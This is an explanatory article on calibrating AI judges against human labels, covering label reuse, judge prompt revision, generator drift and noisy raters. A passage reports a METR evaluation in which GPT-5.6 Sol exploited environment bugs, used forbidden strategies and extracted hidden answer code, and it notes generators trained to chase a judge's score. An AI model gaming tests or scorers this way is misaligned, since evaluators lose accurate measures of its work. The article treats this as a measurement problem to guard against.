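An old winner that beats 99% of possible answers gets a weight of about 2.5, and one that beats only 90% gets 0.025. On average, 200 labelled winners of 16 are as informative as about 88 labelled winners of 64. If the company had labelled one random answer per prompt instead, its 200 labels would be only as informative as about six labelled winners of 64.

The company can also repair the guarantee without weights by generating 48 more answers to each of the 200 calibration prompts and having the judge score them. The old winner will still be the best of 64 for about 50 prompts. The first 16 answers are a random part of the 64, so these remaining winners are a random sample of best-of-64 winners, and their labels remain valid for the exact bound or the conformal rule. If the company needs the full 200, people can label the other 150 or so winners.

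### A revised judge prompt

A new judge prompt changes the scores, so thresholds set with the old prompt no longer apply. The human labels are still valid because people labelled the answers, not the judge's verdicts, so the company can rescore the calibration answers with the new prompt and recalibrate. It also needs to do this when a vendor updates the model behind the judge, which it may not notice unless it regularly rescores some old answers.

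If people labelled only answers above the old cut-off, the company needs a new random sample of answers above the new cut-off. It can reuse existing labels for any sampled answers that people have already labelled.

Rescoring isn't enough if the company used the calibration labels to write the new prompt, for example by reading the disagreements and adding instructions to prevent them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge prompt tuned on 15 code directories reached 80% agreement with human labels on those directories, but 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories. If the suite included those 15 and weighted every repository equally, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. The 15 may also have been easier, but a certificate based on them would still have been badly wrong. The company needs fresh labels, as it does when choosing among many judges.

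### A generator trained against the judge

Training a generator on a judge's scores shifts its outputs toward what the judge rewards, whether or not people agree with the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained generators on judges that don't reason before scoring. The generators' scores from those judges rose, but their scores from a stronger model used as the reference eventually fell.

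Weighting the old labels helps little here, even if people would still judge each answer the same way. Suppose one kind of overrated answer made up 0.1% of the old outputs and makes up 20% of the new ones. Each such answer should get a weight of 200, but a random calibration set of 500 old outputs has about a 61% chance of containing none. If training produces a kind of answer that the old generator never wrote, the old labels include no examples of it to weight.

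The company therefore needs to label outputs from the trained generator after training has finished. If training continues, the next version is another new generator and needs its own labels. A random audit of the winners also works.

#### When the scorer can be exploited

Fresh labels help only if they record whether an output earned its score legitimately. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. In some runs, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

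| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR regards none of these three estimates as a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. The statistical problem is the same as for an AI judge calibrated on human ratings, although METR's scorer was not one. A confidence interval covers chance variation under one labelling rule, but not uncertainty about which rule is right. Discarding doubtful cases isn't neutral either, since it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

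Before labelling starts, a company should decide how raters will treat answers that exploit the judge, and give raters enough information to recognise them. If raters can't recognise the exploit, labelling more answers will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

### Calibration labels reused over many rounds

Reusing labels is safe if nothing learned from them affects what comes next. One threshold calibrated with the exact bound can be used for a year of answers, as long as the answers, judge and raters don't change. The failure probability δ then applies once to the whole year.

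The guarantee can break when the company revises the judge after each failed test and retests it on the same labels. How much this matters depends on what the company learns from a failure. Suppose it learns only that the judge failed, and stops at the first pass. Each new version can then depend on the labels only through the fact that the earlier versions failed, so someone who didn't know the labels could write down in advance the version that would be tested in each round. With at most T rounds, a Bonferroni correction that tests each version at δ/T keeps the guarantee's total failure probability at most δ.

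At α = δ = 0.10, allowing ten rounds raises the minimum for the exact bound from 22 labels to 44. If the company doesn't want to fix the number of rounds, it can test round t at level δ/(t(t + 1)), because these levels add up to at most δ however many rounds it runs. By the tenth round, the minimum is 67 labels.

The correction fails if the company sees more than a pass or a failure. Knowing the exact number of disagreements gives the company more ways to adapt, and once it has read the answers the judge misjudged, it needs new labels for the certificate. The corrections also account only for reuse. If the generator has changed between rounds, labels on the old generator's outputs also have the problems described above.

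### Noisy human labels

Rater mistakes don't always break the guarantee. If the company promises agreement with the majority of three raters, and raters would make the same kinds of mistakes on new answers, the calibration labels measure what it promises. Mistakes become a problem when the company promises agreement with a better label than the calibration set contains, such as an expert's verdict when only crowd workers have labelled the answers.

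The direction of the mistakes then matters. Let a be the share of bad answers that raters accept and b the share of good answers that they reject. If a fraction π of a list is bad, the labels will on average show a bad share of

(1 − a)π + b(1 − π).

The table gives the true bad share of a list for which the labels show 10%.

| Bad answers that raters accept (a) | Good answers that raters reject (b) | True bad share |
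|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 0% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 18.4% |

Most answers in a good list are good, so wrongly labeling even a few of them as bad makes the judge look worse than it is. The company then certifies less than it could, which is consistent with the collapse in certified share when Badshah and colleagues flipped labels at random. If 10% of the answers are truly bad, the labels understate that share only when a, the rate at which bad answers are labeled good, is more than nine times b, the rate at which good answers are labeled bad. That could happen with fluent answers whose errors are hard to spot.

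#### Correcting for the noise

Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, show that noise in the calibration labels can either inflate the FDR of conformal selection or reduce its power. Their correction gives each calibration output that raters labelled bad the weight

w(x) = P(output is truly bad | x) / P(raters label it bad | x).

The method then estimates the share of bad outputs above each score cut-off by adding up these weights, scaling the total to the size of the pool and dividing by the number of pool outputs above the cut-off. It keeps the lowest cut-off at which the estimate is at most α.

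The weights are easiest to estimate when the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. In the simplest case, called randomised response, a random label replaces the true one with probability ε. The company can then skip the weights and relax its limit on the observed bad share from α to

α + ε(1 − α − 1/K),

where K is the number of possible labels. With two labels and α = ε = 0.10, the limit is 14%. The second row of the table describes the same noise, and a list with a true bad share of 10% would indeed show 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 14%.

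To estimate ε, the company needs some answers with reliable labels, and its estimate should err on the low side. In simulations with a true ε of 0.10, assuming a value between 0.05 and 0.10 kept the FDR under control, and the only downside was lower power. Assuming 0.10 when the raters make no mistakes would let through lists in which 14% of the answers are bad.

Yu and colleagues also tested the method on photographs labelled by crowd workers, with a 5% FDR target and 500 to 9,500 calibration images. It controlled the FDR and selected more correctly classified images than an uncorrected method, even though the assumed noise model may not have matched the workers' mistakes. On census data with noise added for privacy and 10,000 calibration records, it stayed close to the target FDR and again had more power than uncorrected conformal selection. Neither test involved AI judges.

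The theorem holds only as the calibration set and the pool grow, which is a serious limitation for short lists. Unlike conformal selection, this method doesn't add 1 to the count of rejected calibration outputs, so when no calibration output labelled bad scores above a cut-off, it estimates the bad share as zero and can certify even a single answer. Suppose the company has 500 labelled answers and 9,500 unlabelled ones, all of them bad. The top-scoring answer is unlabelled with probability 95%, so the method certifies an entirely bad list at least 95% of the time. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that some cut-off meets the target, but a company with 500 labels can't check that assumption for its top ten answers.

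Label noise at the top of the ranking may also differ from noise elsewhere, because an answer that fools the judge by sounding confident may fool raters too. If raters miss 5% of bad answers overall but half of those with the highest scores, a correction based on the 5% will still count only about half of the bad answers at the top. The company has to measure the raters' mistakes on high-scoring answers, for example by having experts relabel a random sample of them.
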